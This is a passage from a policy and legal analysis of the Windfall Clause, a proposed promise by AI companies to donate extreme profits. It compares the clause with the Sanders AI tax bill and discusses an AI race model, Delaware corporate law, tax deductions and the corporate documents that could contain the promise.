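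Analysts who spoke to The Center Square, a news service, warned that companies would move abroad. The bill would still treat a company that moved as American if its managers stayed in the United States or the same shareholders owned more than half of it. This rule would not prevent founders from starting their next company abroad.

The bill has made little progress. As of August, BillTrack50 (2026) listed Sanders as its only sponsor and showed no action since the day he introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

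However, public stakes in AI companies have other supporters. The bill cites proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic for public wealth funds. The Fulcrum describes a smaller plan from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, under which the Treasury would receive 5% stakes worth $800 billion and sell them over ten years.

### A tax or a promise

O'Keefe and colleagues support taxing windfalls and do not offer the Clause as a substitute. An elected legislature has a stronger claim than a private charity to decide how to spend such sums, and they expect companies to comply more reliably with a tax than with a promise.

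The Clause's proponents mainly argue that it could benefit people worldwide, whereas a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that levies it. The $350 billion Sanders dividend would give each American more than $1,000, but if it were divided among everyone alive, each person would get only about $42. Countries with no large AI company would have to find some other way to tax the gains, and many would fail. Researchers at Oxford's Environmental Change Institute make a similar point about the limits of national policies and suggest voluntary contributions from leading AI companies as one answer.

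O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that the best charities do more good per dollar than governments, which often choose expensive projects at home over cheaper and more effective ones abroad. If governments turned out to spend the money better, a distributor could pass it on to them.

"The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good" argued in 2020 that no one could yet establish a binding tax whose revenue would be distributed worldwide. Companies might more readily accept a promise to donate, because donations earn them goodwill that paying taxes does not. The fate of the Sanders bill so far supports the paper's doubts about taxation, but it does not show that companies would sign a Windfall Clause.

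They also worry that if a tax is left until later, a company that had already earned a windfall could spend heavily on lobbying against it, whereas a promise made earlier would already bind the company. This argument has a weakness, which they partly concede. A company powerful enough to defeat a tax may also be powerful enough to escape a contract, and if public anger is strong enough to overcome the company, a legislature could impose the tax after all. The Clause would still have an advantage, because the distributor would need only a court to enforce existing law, while supporters of a tax would need a majority to pass a new law.

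The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues that sharing profits after they are made, by either method, may not be enough to give people a real part in the economy or in politics if economic power is already concentrated by then. It favours spreading the opportunity to benefit from AI before that point. The Sanders bill goes some way towards this by giving the public votes as well as money, but only through seven commissioners and only in one country.

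A company that signed the Clause might also come to owe a windfall tax. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend that a suitable tax could replace the Clause. They would accept a well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy, but not a poorly designed national one. Because it would be hard to define that difference in a contract in advance, they suggest letting the company petition an independent international body, which would decide whether a particular tax should replace all or part of what the company owed under the Clause.

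That body would find it hard to decide whether the Sanders tax should release a company from the Clause. An elected legislature would impose the tax, which would take far more than the Clause, but its benefits would go to Americans. The Treasury would also own half the company, so half of any windfall payment, about $244 billion in the 2060 example, would come out of profits that belonged to the American public. People outside the United States would lose their share if the body released the company. Otherwise, private shareholders would bear half of the windfall payment after already giving up half their company.

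## Why a company would sign, and whether its directors may

No law requires a company to sign the Windfall Clause, so its supporters have to explain what a signatory would gain. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing would earn a company goodwill, help it recruit staff, and reduce the risk that governments or activists would turn against it. These gains also matter legally, because directors who give away a company's money need some reason to think the company will benefit.

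### Goodwill, recruitment and political risk

The argument about goodwill draws on research into corporate social responsibility, meaning what companies do for society beyond their legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies in which companies with better social records also had better financial results. A good reputation may raise profits, or profitable companies may be able to afford more good works. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that both happen, in a "virtuous cycle". They also cite David Vogel, who concluded that such spending makes business sense only for some companies, mainly those that have built a brand on it and those prominent enough for activists to target. The leading AI companies are prominent, so they may belong to the second group.

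O'Keefe and colleagues call the Clause a "convincing, costly signal" of good intentions, but they also argue that it costs a company very little at the time of signing. If the public agrees that the promise is nearly free, it may not be very impressed. They reply that people could value the Clause as a kind of insurance. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may worry less knowing the promise exists, even if no windfall ever comes. The company would also enjoy any goodwill from the day it signed, long before it had to pay.

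On recruitment, O'Keefe and colleagues cite a Norwegian finding that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Nyborg and Zhang (2011), in *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?*, matched the 2007 earnings of about 109,000 full-time employees with surveys of students and young professionals. Respondents chose up to five employers they would most like to work for and ticked the qualities they associated with each. A company's reputation score was the share of respondents choosing it who ticked social responsibility.

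The 38% is the predicted pay difference between a company that scores 1 and one that scores 0, although no company scored above 0.88. It is also not adjusted for industry, so part of it may reflect pay differences between industries such as oil and health care. When Nyborg and Zhang adjusted for industry and other company characteristics, the difference fell to between 18% and 24% for men and to about 6% or less for women.

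Even these figures are a little high, because the study treats effects on the logarithm of wages as percentages, which overstates large reductions. The 38% reduction should be 32%, and the 18% reduction should be 17%. Most companies' scores also differ by much less than the full range. For a typical difference of one standard deviation, the lowest estimate for men implies wages about 3% lower.

The sample also leaves out companies that nobody picked as an ideal employer, and the study can't show that reputation caused the lower pay. But other research has found similar results. Columbia Business School describes work by Vanessa Burbano, who found that workers ask for less from companies that advertise their social responsibility, and that the best performers are the most willing to give up pay. *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, a working paper, offers evidence that sustainable companies attract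 and keep talented people at lower wages.

None of this research concerns promises like the Windfall Clause or AI researchers, who often receive part of their pay in shares. The Clause would make those shares worth less in a windfall, so a company that signed might become more attractive to some recruits while offering all of them slightly less. But AI companies compete hard for researchers, and staff at Google and Microsoft have protested against military and immigration contracts. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that employees' enthusiasm would probably strongly influence whether companies adopted the idea. He also said that managers might simply like it, a motive the 2020 report doesn't list.

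Mass unemployment and extreme inequality could lead governments to heavily tax a company with an enormous windfall, or to seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues think the Clause might reduce this political risk, since the company would already be sharing its profits. A government that nationalised the company might also anger other countries whose people expected a share.

Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, had a similar idea. It made so much money during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits. The company clearly thought generosity might protect it, but the episode is no evidence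 that it would have. A modern legislature might also give a company little credit for money promised mostly to foreigners, who can't vote in its elections.

### The race model

A Windfall Clause might also make developing AI less dangerous for the companies themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the Clause to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's earlier model of an AI race.

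In the model, several companies race to build a transformative AI system. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, which is how fast it could go if it ignored safety. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it avoids a disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

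A company gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival does. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.

Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its closest rival can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*, or accept defeat and expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival gains nothing by overtaking if *s* is at most *d*/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d* is at least *e*. With *e* at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

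Under the Clause, the winner gives away a share *t* of the prize. Let *v* be the value a company places on the whole prize when someone gives it to good causes, where 1 is as good as winning and keeping it and 0 is as bad as a disaster. (Bova and colleagues use 1 − *v*, which they call donation enmity.) If there is no disaster, the payoffs are:

- winner: (1 − *t*) + *tv*
- each loser: (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *tv*

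The difference between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to (1 − *t*)*e*. If the winner gives away everything, the difference is zero, and no company gains by cutting safety to overtake another. The leader can then be completely safe, and every company gets *v*.

The drawback of joining is that a company usually values money it donates less than money it keeps. Before the companies know who is ahead, they will agree to give away the whole prize if *v* is greater than the payoff they expect without a Clause. The table uses the paper's formulas, with *e* set to 0.5 and the maximum capability set to 2.

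| Companies in the race | Risk of disaster without a Clause | Expected payoff without a Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.19 |

Bova and colleagues find that more dangerous competition makes joining more common, because the race becomes so bad for everyone that companies lose little by giving up the prize. Two companies would join only if they valued the donated prize at 0.58 or more, while ten would join at 0.19. Part of the effect is that each company is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

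For a shareholder who cares only about money, *v* is 0. The Clause then shrinks the prize for winner and losers alike, does not change the temptation to cut safety, and is never worth joining. So in the model, companies have a reason to sign only if the people who control them care a good deal about what the donations achieve.

It also assumes a far larger promise than O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind. Under their illustrative Windfall Function, a company earning 2% of gross world product would give away about a tenth of its profits. If two companies in the model promised a tenth of the prize and valued donations at 0.6, the risk of disaster would fall only from 23% to 22%. Their expected payoff would fall slightly, from 0.578 to 0.576, whereas promising the whole prize would raise it to 0.6.

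The model also assumes that every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues suggest a Clause that takes effect only once all of them have joined, so that no company has to go first, but this lets a single refusal stop the whole scheme. The model further assumes that a disaster hurts all companies equally and that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. A company that expected to survive its rival's accident would have less reason to join.

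Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. This is too optimistic about the leader, because they compare having no Clause with having one suited to the race at that point, which might require a smaller promise. A leader that had already promised everything would be better off without the Clause whenever it could have reached a safety level above *v* on its own. With two companies and *v* at 0.6, that happens 72% of the time. The model supports a very large promise made early by a whole industry and hard to escape, but it provides much less support for one company signing alone.

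### The directors' power to give money away

Delaware law expressly allows corporations to donate to charity, but directors must use this power in the company's interests. They owe the company a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to make decisions properly.

Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule to most such decisions. They will not second-guess directors who have no personal interest in a decision, have informed themselves about it, and rationally believe that it is best for the company. The benefit can be uncertain or hard to measure, so directors don't have to prove that the Clause would lower wages or prevent nationalisation. The economic evidence for its benefits is weak, but it may well be enough for a court.

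Charitable gifts must also be "reasonable". Delaware courts judge this using the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate charitable gifts, which is 10% of taxable income, though they treat it as a guide and not a fixed ceiling. The guide is awkward for a young AI company that is making losses, because it has no taxable income from which to calculate the 10%.

The courts showed how tolerant they could be in a dispute over an art museum. Armand Hammer, the chief executive of Occidental Petroleum, wanted a home for his art collection. In 1989 the company's directors approved about $50 million for a new building, parking and renovations, and $35.6 million for an annuity to fund the museum's early running costs. The company would also let the museum, which would carry Hammer's name, use the space rent-free for 30 years. Occidental had earned $574 million before tax the previous year.

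Shareholders sued, and some of them agreed to a settlement that gave the company more recognition and limited its future spending on Hammer's charities. Others objected that the settlement was too weak. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main court for company disputes, approved it in *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), and the Supreme Court of Delaware rejected the objectors' appeal in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991). The objectors put the gift at 15% to 17% of the company's net income and others put it at 7%, but neither court decided which figure was right.

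O'Keefe cites the case as a shocking example of how lenient the business judgment rule is. But the courts never held a trial on whether the gift was lawful. The Court of Chancery found it "highly probable" that the rule would protect the directors, and accepted a settlement partly for that reason. The Supreme Court of Delaware then considered only whether the lower court had abused its discretion. The case supports the Clause, but less firmly than a ruling that the gift was lawful would have.

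The Occidental case also shows how much care a board may need to take. Occidental's directors received a 96-page legal memorandum ten days before they met, along with tax advice. They gave the decision to a committee of eight outside directors, who had no connection with the museum. The committee hired its own lawyers after the Court of Chancery criticised it for not having any. A board considering the Windfall Clause would be wise to do at least as much, including getting a written estimate of the cost.

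Directors' links to the distributor would matter too. Delaware courts have found that a manager employed by a nonprofit is not independent of its major donors. O'Keefe and colleagues infer that a manager who directed company money to their own nonprofit employer would lose the rule's protection. Merely sitting on a charity's board has not had that effect.

*The Windfall Clause* reports that no American court has struck down a corporate gift in the handful of modern cases. But most of those gifts were tiny compared with a windfall payment, and O'Keefe accepts that a Delaware court might treat such an unusual contract differently. Even if directors may sign, preferred investors may have a right to veto the decision, and shareholders could still sue years later to stop a payment.

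### Judging the promise on the day of signing

A payment of $488 billion would be hard to defend as an ordinary corporate gift. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should instead consider what the promise was worth when the directors made it. They rely on the reasoning behind the business judgment rule, which is that directors would avoid worthwhile risks if courts judged risky decisions by how they turned out.

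"The Windfall Clause" draws its main analogy with stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. In 2005 Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares at 6 cents each. Earlier that year, investors had valued the company at about $100 million. He used the options in 2012 and 2013 to buy 120 million shares, for a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were probably reasonable in 2005 because nobody knew what the shares would be worth, although a gain that large would have been absurd as pay for running a small start-up.

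The analogy with stock options is good on timing. In a 2007 case about Tyson Foods, a Delaware court took the same approach, saying that the relevant cost of a promised benefit was the risk the company took on when it made the contract. The analogy is weaker on what the company gets in return. Under both options and the Clause, the company pays most when its shareholders have done best. But options reward an employee for making the shares more valuable, while the distributor does nothing to increase the company's profits.

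A board should also recognize that a promise can have a cost even if the company pays nothing at first. O'Keefe and colleagues note that Zuckerberg's options technically had a market value of zero when Facebook issued them, since he would have paid the full current price for the shares. But an option to buy at today's price is worth something, because the price may rise. The Windfall Clause likewise has a cost from the start, which depends on how likely a windfall is and how soon it might come.

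### From $649 million to $303 billion

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that cost for a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did earn that much, it would owe $488.12 billion every year forever, and otherwise it would owe nothing. Because money due later costs less today, they discount future payments at 10% a year, roughly the return investors require from internet software companies.

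They do this by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. For payments that start after 41 years, the total is:

$488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ $64.9 billion

A 1% chance of owing that amount gives an expected cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars. *The Windfall Clause* compares this with the $414 million, also in 2010 dollars, that Gilead Sciences gave as the largest corporate cash donor of 2015.

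The usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1 for each year, since $100 invested today at 10% becomes $110. Multiplying by 0.9 discounts slightly more heavily, at about 11.1%, and over 41 years the difference adds up. Dividing by 1.1 raises the estimate to $1.08 billion. That is still a small price for a large company. The assumptions about chance and timing matter much more:

| Chance of a windfall | Years until first payment | Expected cost when signing |
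|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $1.08 billion |
| 10% | 41 | $10.8 billion |
| 1% | 6 | $30.3 billion |
| 10% | 6 | $303 billion |

A company that thought it had a 10% chance of a windfall in six years would be making a promise worth about 730 times Gilead's donations. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the $488 billion payment is based on the much larger world economy forecast for 2060. The same share of the $128 trillion that the world will produce in 2026 would be $233 billion a year. The expected cost would then be about $145 billion, which few boards would consider cheap.

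A 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year, starting in six years, is worth about $3.1 trillion today before tax. The Clause would take just under a tenth of that, the same share it would take of a remote windfall in 2060. O'Keefe and colleagues' claim that the Clause is cheap depends on the windfall being unlikely and far away. Shareholders who believe it is near are already paying for part of it in the price of their shares, and would notice the loss.

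The directors would then need to expect much larger benefits. Goodwill and easier hiring are unlikely to be worth $303 billion. Lower political risk might be, because it is the one benefit that grows with the windfall. If signing made governments about ten percentage points less likely to confiscate the entire windfall, the Clause would roughly pay for itself. A board could rationally believe signing would do that, but there is very little evidence for such a political forecast.

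So the legal argument still holds, but it is weaker. Directors could no longer say that the promise costs almost nothing, and would have to explain why it was worth the cost. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that "the clock is ticking" and wanted companies to sign early.

### What the company could deduct from its taxes

A tax deduction would reduce the cost of the payments. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, an American corporation could deduct charitable gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. Congress changed the rule in 2025. For tax years beginning in 2026 or later, a corporation can deduct only the part of its gifts that falls between 1% and 10% of its taxable income, so it can deduct at most 9% of that income in a year.

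The table compares these limits with the illustrative Windfall Function. It assumes that the company makes no other gifts and that its taxable income equals its pre-tax profit.

| Profits as a share of GWP | Payment as a share of profits | Deductible in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 0.5% | nothing |
| 1% | 0.9% | nothing |
| 1.5% | 7.3% | 6.3% of profits |
| 2% | 10.4% | 9% of profits |
| 10% | 18.1% | 9% of profits |

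A company in the 1% bracket always owes less than 1% of its total profits, so the new floor removes the deduction for the whole bracket. NVIDIA, with recent yearly profits of 0.21% of GWP, would owe $1.4 billion. Its floor would be about $2.7 billion, so the payment would reduce its taxes only if it also made other large gifts. Ordinary corporate giving, the model for the 1% rate, now often earns no deduction either.

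In the 20% bracket, the payment passes the floor when profits reach about 1.005% of GWP and reaches the 10% limit at about 1.9%. A company can carry any amount above the limit forward for up to five years, but this helps only if it owes less in one of those years. In the 2060 example, under today's rules, the company could deduct $438 billion of its $488 billion payment, which would save it $92 billion in tax at the current federal rate of 21%.

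These figures are the best case. A multinational's taxable income in the United States may be much smaller than its worldwide profit, which would lower the limits. The deduction also depends on who distributes the money. A corporation can deduct gifts only to charities organised in the United States, and if the charity is a trust or fund, it must also spend the money there. A charity set up as a corporation may spend it abroad. Gifts to a Guernsey trust or a Swiss association, two of the forms once considered for the Windfall Trust, would normally not be deductible.

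The company might try to avoid the limits by treating the payment as a business expense. It would then have to show that it expected a financial return in proportion to what it paid. The directors would have made a similar argument when they signed, but tax officials would be much harder to persuade than a court applying the business judgment rule.

### Public benefit corporations and craigslist

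Directors can justify signing more easily in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit.

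In an ordinary corporation, directors who sign the Clause need to connect it with the long-term interests of shareholders. *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 Court of Chancery decision, shows what can happen if they don't. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a classified advertising website that charged for very few ads. eBay owned a little over a quarter of the company and had launched a competing site. The two men adopted a plan that would have heavily diluted eBay's stake if eBay bought more shares. They defended the plan as a way to preserve craigslist's culture of public service.

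The court struck the plan down. It held that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its shareholders, and that they could not use such a plan to protect a policy of openly declining to do so. The ruling doesn't forbid the Clause, because the case concerned a defence against another shareholder, which courts examine more strictly than a charitable gift. But it makes it risky for directors to state their motives frankly. If they signed because they thought a company should share its wealth with humanity, and recorded no benefit to the business, they would invite a similar objection. This is a real danger if managers' own enthusiasm is what gets a Clause signed, as O'Keefe expects.

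The directors of a public benefit corporation could give that reason openly, provided the Clause served the purpose in the charter. Sharing the gains from AI fits a purpose such as developing AI for the benefit of humanity. It would fit less well if the stated purpose were to improve medical diagnosis. The law treats the directors as having met their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that at least some people of sound judgement would approve.

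Directors would still have to take shareholders' interests seriously. The law sets no percentage that they may give away, and Delaware courts have had few occasions to say how far directors can favor other interests over those of shareholders. A promise with an expected cost of $303 billion would test that limit. Directors are equally free not to sign. Only shareholders, not the people who would receive the windfall payments, can sue over how directors balance these interests. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

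## Which documents could hold the promise

Directors who decide to adopt the Windfall Clause must also choose a document to put it in, and some documents are much easier to cancel than others. The company could sign a separate contract with the distributor, write the promise into its charter, add it to the investor agreements from a funding round, or give the distributor a warrant or shares. The table compares these choices for a Delaware company that uses the NVCA's model documents.

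| Document | Binds | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Later shareholders | After a stock-market listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the distributor | The company | The distributor | The company and the distributor together | Own part of a company that owes the money | Continues |
| Charter | The company and all its shareholders | Shareholders, including the distributor if it holds shares | The board and the shareholders, sometimes with separate votes by class | Hold their shares subject to it | Continues, unless the company adopts a new charter |
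| Investor agreements | Those who sign | Those who sign | Usually the company and a majority of the preferred stock | Don't have to sign, but the company stays bound | Many terms end |
| Warrant or shares | The company | The distributor, as holder | For a warrant, the company and the distributor; for share rights, as for the charter | Own a smaller percentage once the company issues the shares | Depends on the terms |

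### A contract with the distributor

O'Keefe and colleagues have this form in mind, and the company can't change its terms alone. People who buy shares later don't sign anything, but they are buying part of a company that already owes the money, as they would be if it had issued a bond.

American courts normally enforce a promise only if each side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The distributor could meet this requirement by agreeing to publicise the company's giving or to set up charitable programmes. If the distributor gave nothing, O'Keefe and colleagues would rely on the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law that treats a pledge to charity as binding even without proof that the pledge led anyone to act. In one example, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the promise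 binds the donor's estate.

A pledge is a weaker basis for a claim to hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the *Restatement*, a court may award less than the full promise, and California and New York still require evidence that someone acted on the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up the distributor, or persuading another company to sign, would be enough. A contract with real duties on both sides would not need that evidence.

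A more serious weakness is that the company and the distributor can end their contract whenever both agree. Before a windfall, the distributor would have little money and might depend on the company for its running costs, so its managers might release the company from the promise in exchange for a modest gift. An outsider with the right to sue those managers (a "contract plaintiff") could challenge them afterwards, but it would be safer to require an independent body's consent before any change took effect.

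### Investor agreements

Investors would bear much of the cost of the Clause, which may be a reason to put it in an agreement that they sign. NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* is a better candidate than its *Right of First Refusal and Co-Sale Agreement*, because it already contains covenants, which are promises about how the company will run its business. The co-sale agreement mainly concerns founders' sales of their own shares, so a promise about the company's profits would be out of place there.

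The company and the "Requisite Holders" can amend or end almost any term of that agreement, and the change binds everyone who signed. Before a listing, the Requisite Holders are investors with a majority of the preferred stock, or another percentage the parties choose. If a company has 100 million shares, 60 million of them preferred, two investors with 16 million preferred shares each would together own 32% of the company and could join it in deleting the Clause, even if every other investor objected.

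Everyone who could vote on the deletion would gain from it financially, because they own the company and it would keep the money. A distributor that hadn't signed would have no say, because the model gives outsiders no rights unless it expressly provides for them.

The distributor could get some protection by joining the agreement. Under the model, no one can change a provision that names a particular investor, or this rule itself, without that investor's consent. But the model's "investors" are normally buyers of preferred stock, so the distributor would have to hold some, or the parties would have to extend the rule to it.

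The Clause could also disappear in any new funding round, because the company and its investors usually replace the whole agreement then, and a new investor might refuse to accept the Clause. The model's standard wording also cancels any other agreement between the same parties on the same subject. If the distributor had joined the agreement, the company might later argue that this wording had cancelled a separate windfall contract. The argument looks weak, because giving away profits is a different subject from investors' rights, but a sentence exempting the windfall contract would rule it out.

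The greatest difficulty is that investors' information rights and most of the company's covenants end immediately before its first public offering. A company would probably go public long before it earned 1% of gross world product, so a Windfall Clause among the ordinary covenants would expire before any large payment came due.

The parties could have the Clause continue after listing, as investors' rights to have the company register their shares for public sale already do. But the Clause would then be even easier to cancel. After a listing, the Requisite Holders are the investors with a majority of the "Registrable Securities", and shares that investors sell on the stock market generally no longer count towards that total. If the investors in the example had sold all but 10 million of their shares, the company and holders of just over 5 million shares, about 5% of the company, could together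 end the Clause.

### The charter

A charter is harder to change than an investor agreement. The law firm Gesmer points out that the charter is the only NVCA document a company files with a government agency.

If a company has more than one class of stock, the Delaware Code requires its charter to set out the powers, preferences and rights of each class. The charter may also authorise the board to fix the terms of new stock by resolution, though the NVCA's drafters consider that unusual in a venture-backed company.

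Section 151(a) of the Delaware Code allows these rights to depend on facts outside the charter. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 1, Title 8, Section 151, Delaware Code* (1994) added that such facts include any event, such as "a determination or action by any person or body". An estimate of GWP from the World Bank or the IMF seems to qualify. The charter must make clear how the outside fact affects the right, so it should specify whose estimate to use, which edition, and how to convert currencies.

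A company could use these rules to create a class of one share and issue that share to the distributor. The share would carry no vote and no dividend until profits passed 0.1% of GWP. From then on, its yearly dividend would equal the amount due under the Windfall Function.

The rights attached to a share can depend on facts outside the charter, such as who owns the share. The charter of Bumble, which runs dating apps, gives ten votes to each share owned by a party to a particular stockholders' agreement and one vote to every other share. A shareholder argued that votes could not depend on who owned a share, but the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the charter. By similar reasoning, a charter might make the windfall dividend payable only while an approved distributor held the special share, so that the distributor couldn't sell the right to the dividend to a hedge fund.

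A promise in the charter alone to give away part of any windfall would be less effective. Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract between a company and its shareholders, so a distributor without shares might be unable to enforce it. The special share solves that problem, but its holder would receive a dividend, while a distributor with a contract would be a creditor. Delaware companies can pay dividends only from funds the law allows.

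The board normally proposes a charter amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class, that class also votes separately, even if its shares normally carry no vote. As the only shareholder in its class, the distributor could therefore block an amendment removing the windfall dividend.

The company might avoid that vote by merging. The notes to the model charter cite a 2019 case about NRC Group Holdings, whose preferred holders could veto certain actions. The company merged in a way that turned their shares into common stock of a new holding company, and the court found that their veto did not apply. The NVCA now words its vetoes to cover changes made "by amendment, merger, consolidation" and several other routes. The distributor's share would need the same wording.

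A listing could also end the special share. Companies usually adopt a new charter when they list, and their preferred stock converts to common stock. Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents and What's Next* (2024) reports that the NVCA forms now offer the same mandatory conversion for a direct listing, in which a company's shares begin trading without the usual underwritten sale. If the conversion included the distributor's special share, a claim to billions of dollars a year could become one share of common stock. To prevent this, the old charter would have to exempt the special share from conversion, and the new charter would have to include it.

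### A warrant or a grant of shares

A warrant is a contract, so the distributor could enforce it and the company couldn't change it alone. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a company could promise to issue shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value passed a certain level. It could do this with a contingent convertible bond, a debt that the holder can exchange for shares only in defined circumstances, in this case a windfall.

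They recommend shares without votes, partly because a distributor with a large voting stake would gain control as well as money. A company with no suitable class of non-voting stock would first have to amend its charter to create one. The charter also limits how many shares the company can issue, and the NVCA's drafters warn that many venture investors won't authorise a significant number of extra shares. If a company promised shares it had no power to issue, it would need another vote at the worst time, when the shares were worth most.

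Once the distributor held shares, the directors would owe it the same duties they owe other shareholders. A distributor that held only a warrant would have to rely on the warrant's written terms. Those terms would need to cover a listing or a sale of the company, because warrants in start-ups often expire or convert when either happens.

### The Moelis case

A court can also strike down a contract that takes decisions away from the board, which Delaware law puts in charge of a company's business. In 2014 Moelis & Company, an investment bank, signed an agreement that gave its founder a veto over many board decisions. Nearly nine years later, a pension fund that owned shares sued, and in 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down several of the terms. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), the court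 recognised that those terms would have been valid in the charter.

Many companies had similar agreements with their investors. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) describes the ruling as the catalyst for a 2024 amendment to Delaware's corporation law, section 122(18). The amendment lets a company promise its current or prospective shareholders that it will take or avoid certain actions, or get someone's consent first. The promise can't include anything that would be unlawful in a charter, and the company must receive something in return. Morgan Lewis gives restrictions on the shareholder's actions or share transfers as an example of what the company might receive.

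The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling on 20 January 2026 (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The decision depended on the difference between a void term, which has no legal effect from the start, and a voidable one, which stands unless someone challenges it successfully. The court held that the terms were at most voidable because the company could lawfully have adopted them by amending its charter (Mondaq, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*).

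Under a defence called laches, courts can reject a challenge to a voidable term if the challenger waited unreasonably long. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the time to sue began when the company signed the agreement in 2014, so the pension fund was too late. Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* says the court expressly declined to decide whether the terms were valid. The 2024 amendment did not apply to the case.

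A simple promise to pay money probably never needed section 122(18), because it leaves the board free to run the company, much as a loan does. The section matters more if the distributor can also veto decisions, such as a sale of the AI business to a buyer that won't take on the Clause. The section would not cover a distributor that held no shares and had no prospect of any. Giving the distributor a warrant or a single share could bring it within the section, and it could promise in return not to sell that stake.

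The Supreme Court's decision also makes the Clause somewhat safer. If a shareholder waited until a windfall to object that the contract took power from the board, the company could argue that the time limit for suing began at signing. That argument works only if the defect makes the contract voidable rather than void.

### Whose consent the company would need

The charter usually gives preferred investors protective provisions, a list of actions the company can't take without their approval. The list described here is from the September 2023 edition of the model charter. NVCA (2025) has since announced updates to five of its model documents.

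The list covers mergers and sales, charter amendments, new shares, dividends and share buybacks, borrowing, subsidiaries and the size of the board. It even has an optional item on cryptocurrency. But it has no general item on large gifts, so preferred holders might have no veto over a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars in cash. Other forms of the Clause would need their approval:

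| Form of the Clause | Approval needed under the model charter |
|---|---|
| Unsecured promise of cash | Probably none from preferred holders as a class |
| Promise of cash secured on the company's assets | Approval to create a security interest, unless an agreed exception applies |
| Special share for the distributor | Approval to amend the charter and to create and issue the share |
| Warrant | Approval to take on an obligation to issue shares, if the charter includes that optional wording, and to authorise more shares if there are too few |

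Companies negotiate their own lists, and an investor in a large AI company might well insist on an item about gifts. The model *Investors' Rights Agreement* also reserves some decisions for directors chosen by the investors. These directors owe duties to the company and all its shareholders, so they would have to consider whether the Clause was good for the company. But an investor voting its own shares can generally refuse just because the Clause would cost it money.

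Delaware law also gives a class of stock a separate vote on some charter amendments, including those that harm its special rights. According to the NVCA's drafters, creating a new class that ranks equal to or above the existing preferred stock generally doesn't count as harm. Existing investors would therefore have a separate vote on creating a high-ranking share for the distributor only if their protective provisions gave them one.

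If the distributor received shares or a warrant, the company might also need investors to waive their right to buy new shares first and their anti-dilution rights. Anti-dilution rights can entitle investors to more shares when the company issues new ones for less than they paid.

If a company acts without a required consent, the consequences depend on a few optional words in its charter. In a 2010 case, a company issued loan notes without the approval required from its preferred stockholders. The Court of Chancery refused to cancel the notes because cancellation could bankrupt the company, while money could compensate the investor. The model charter now offers optional wording that makes any unapproved act "null and void ab initio", meaning void from the beginning. Delaware courts have since refused to weigh fairness in this way in cases about other agreements with such wording.

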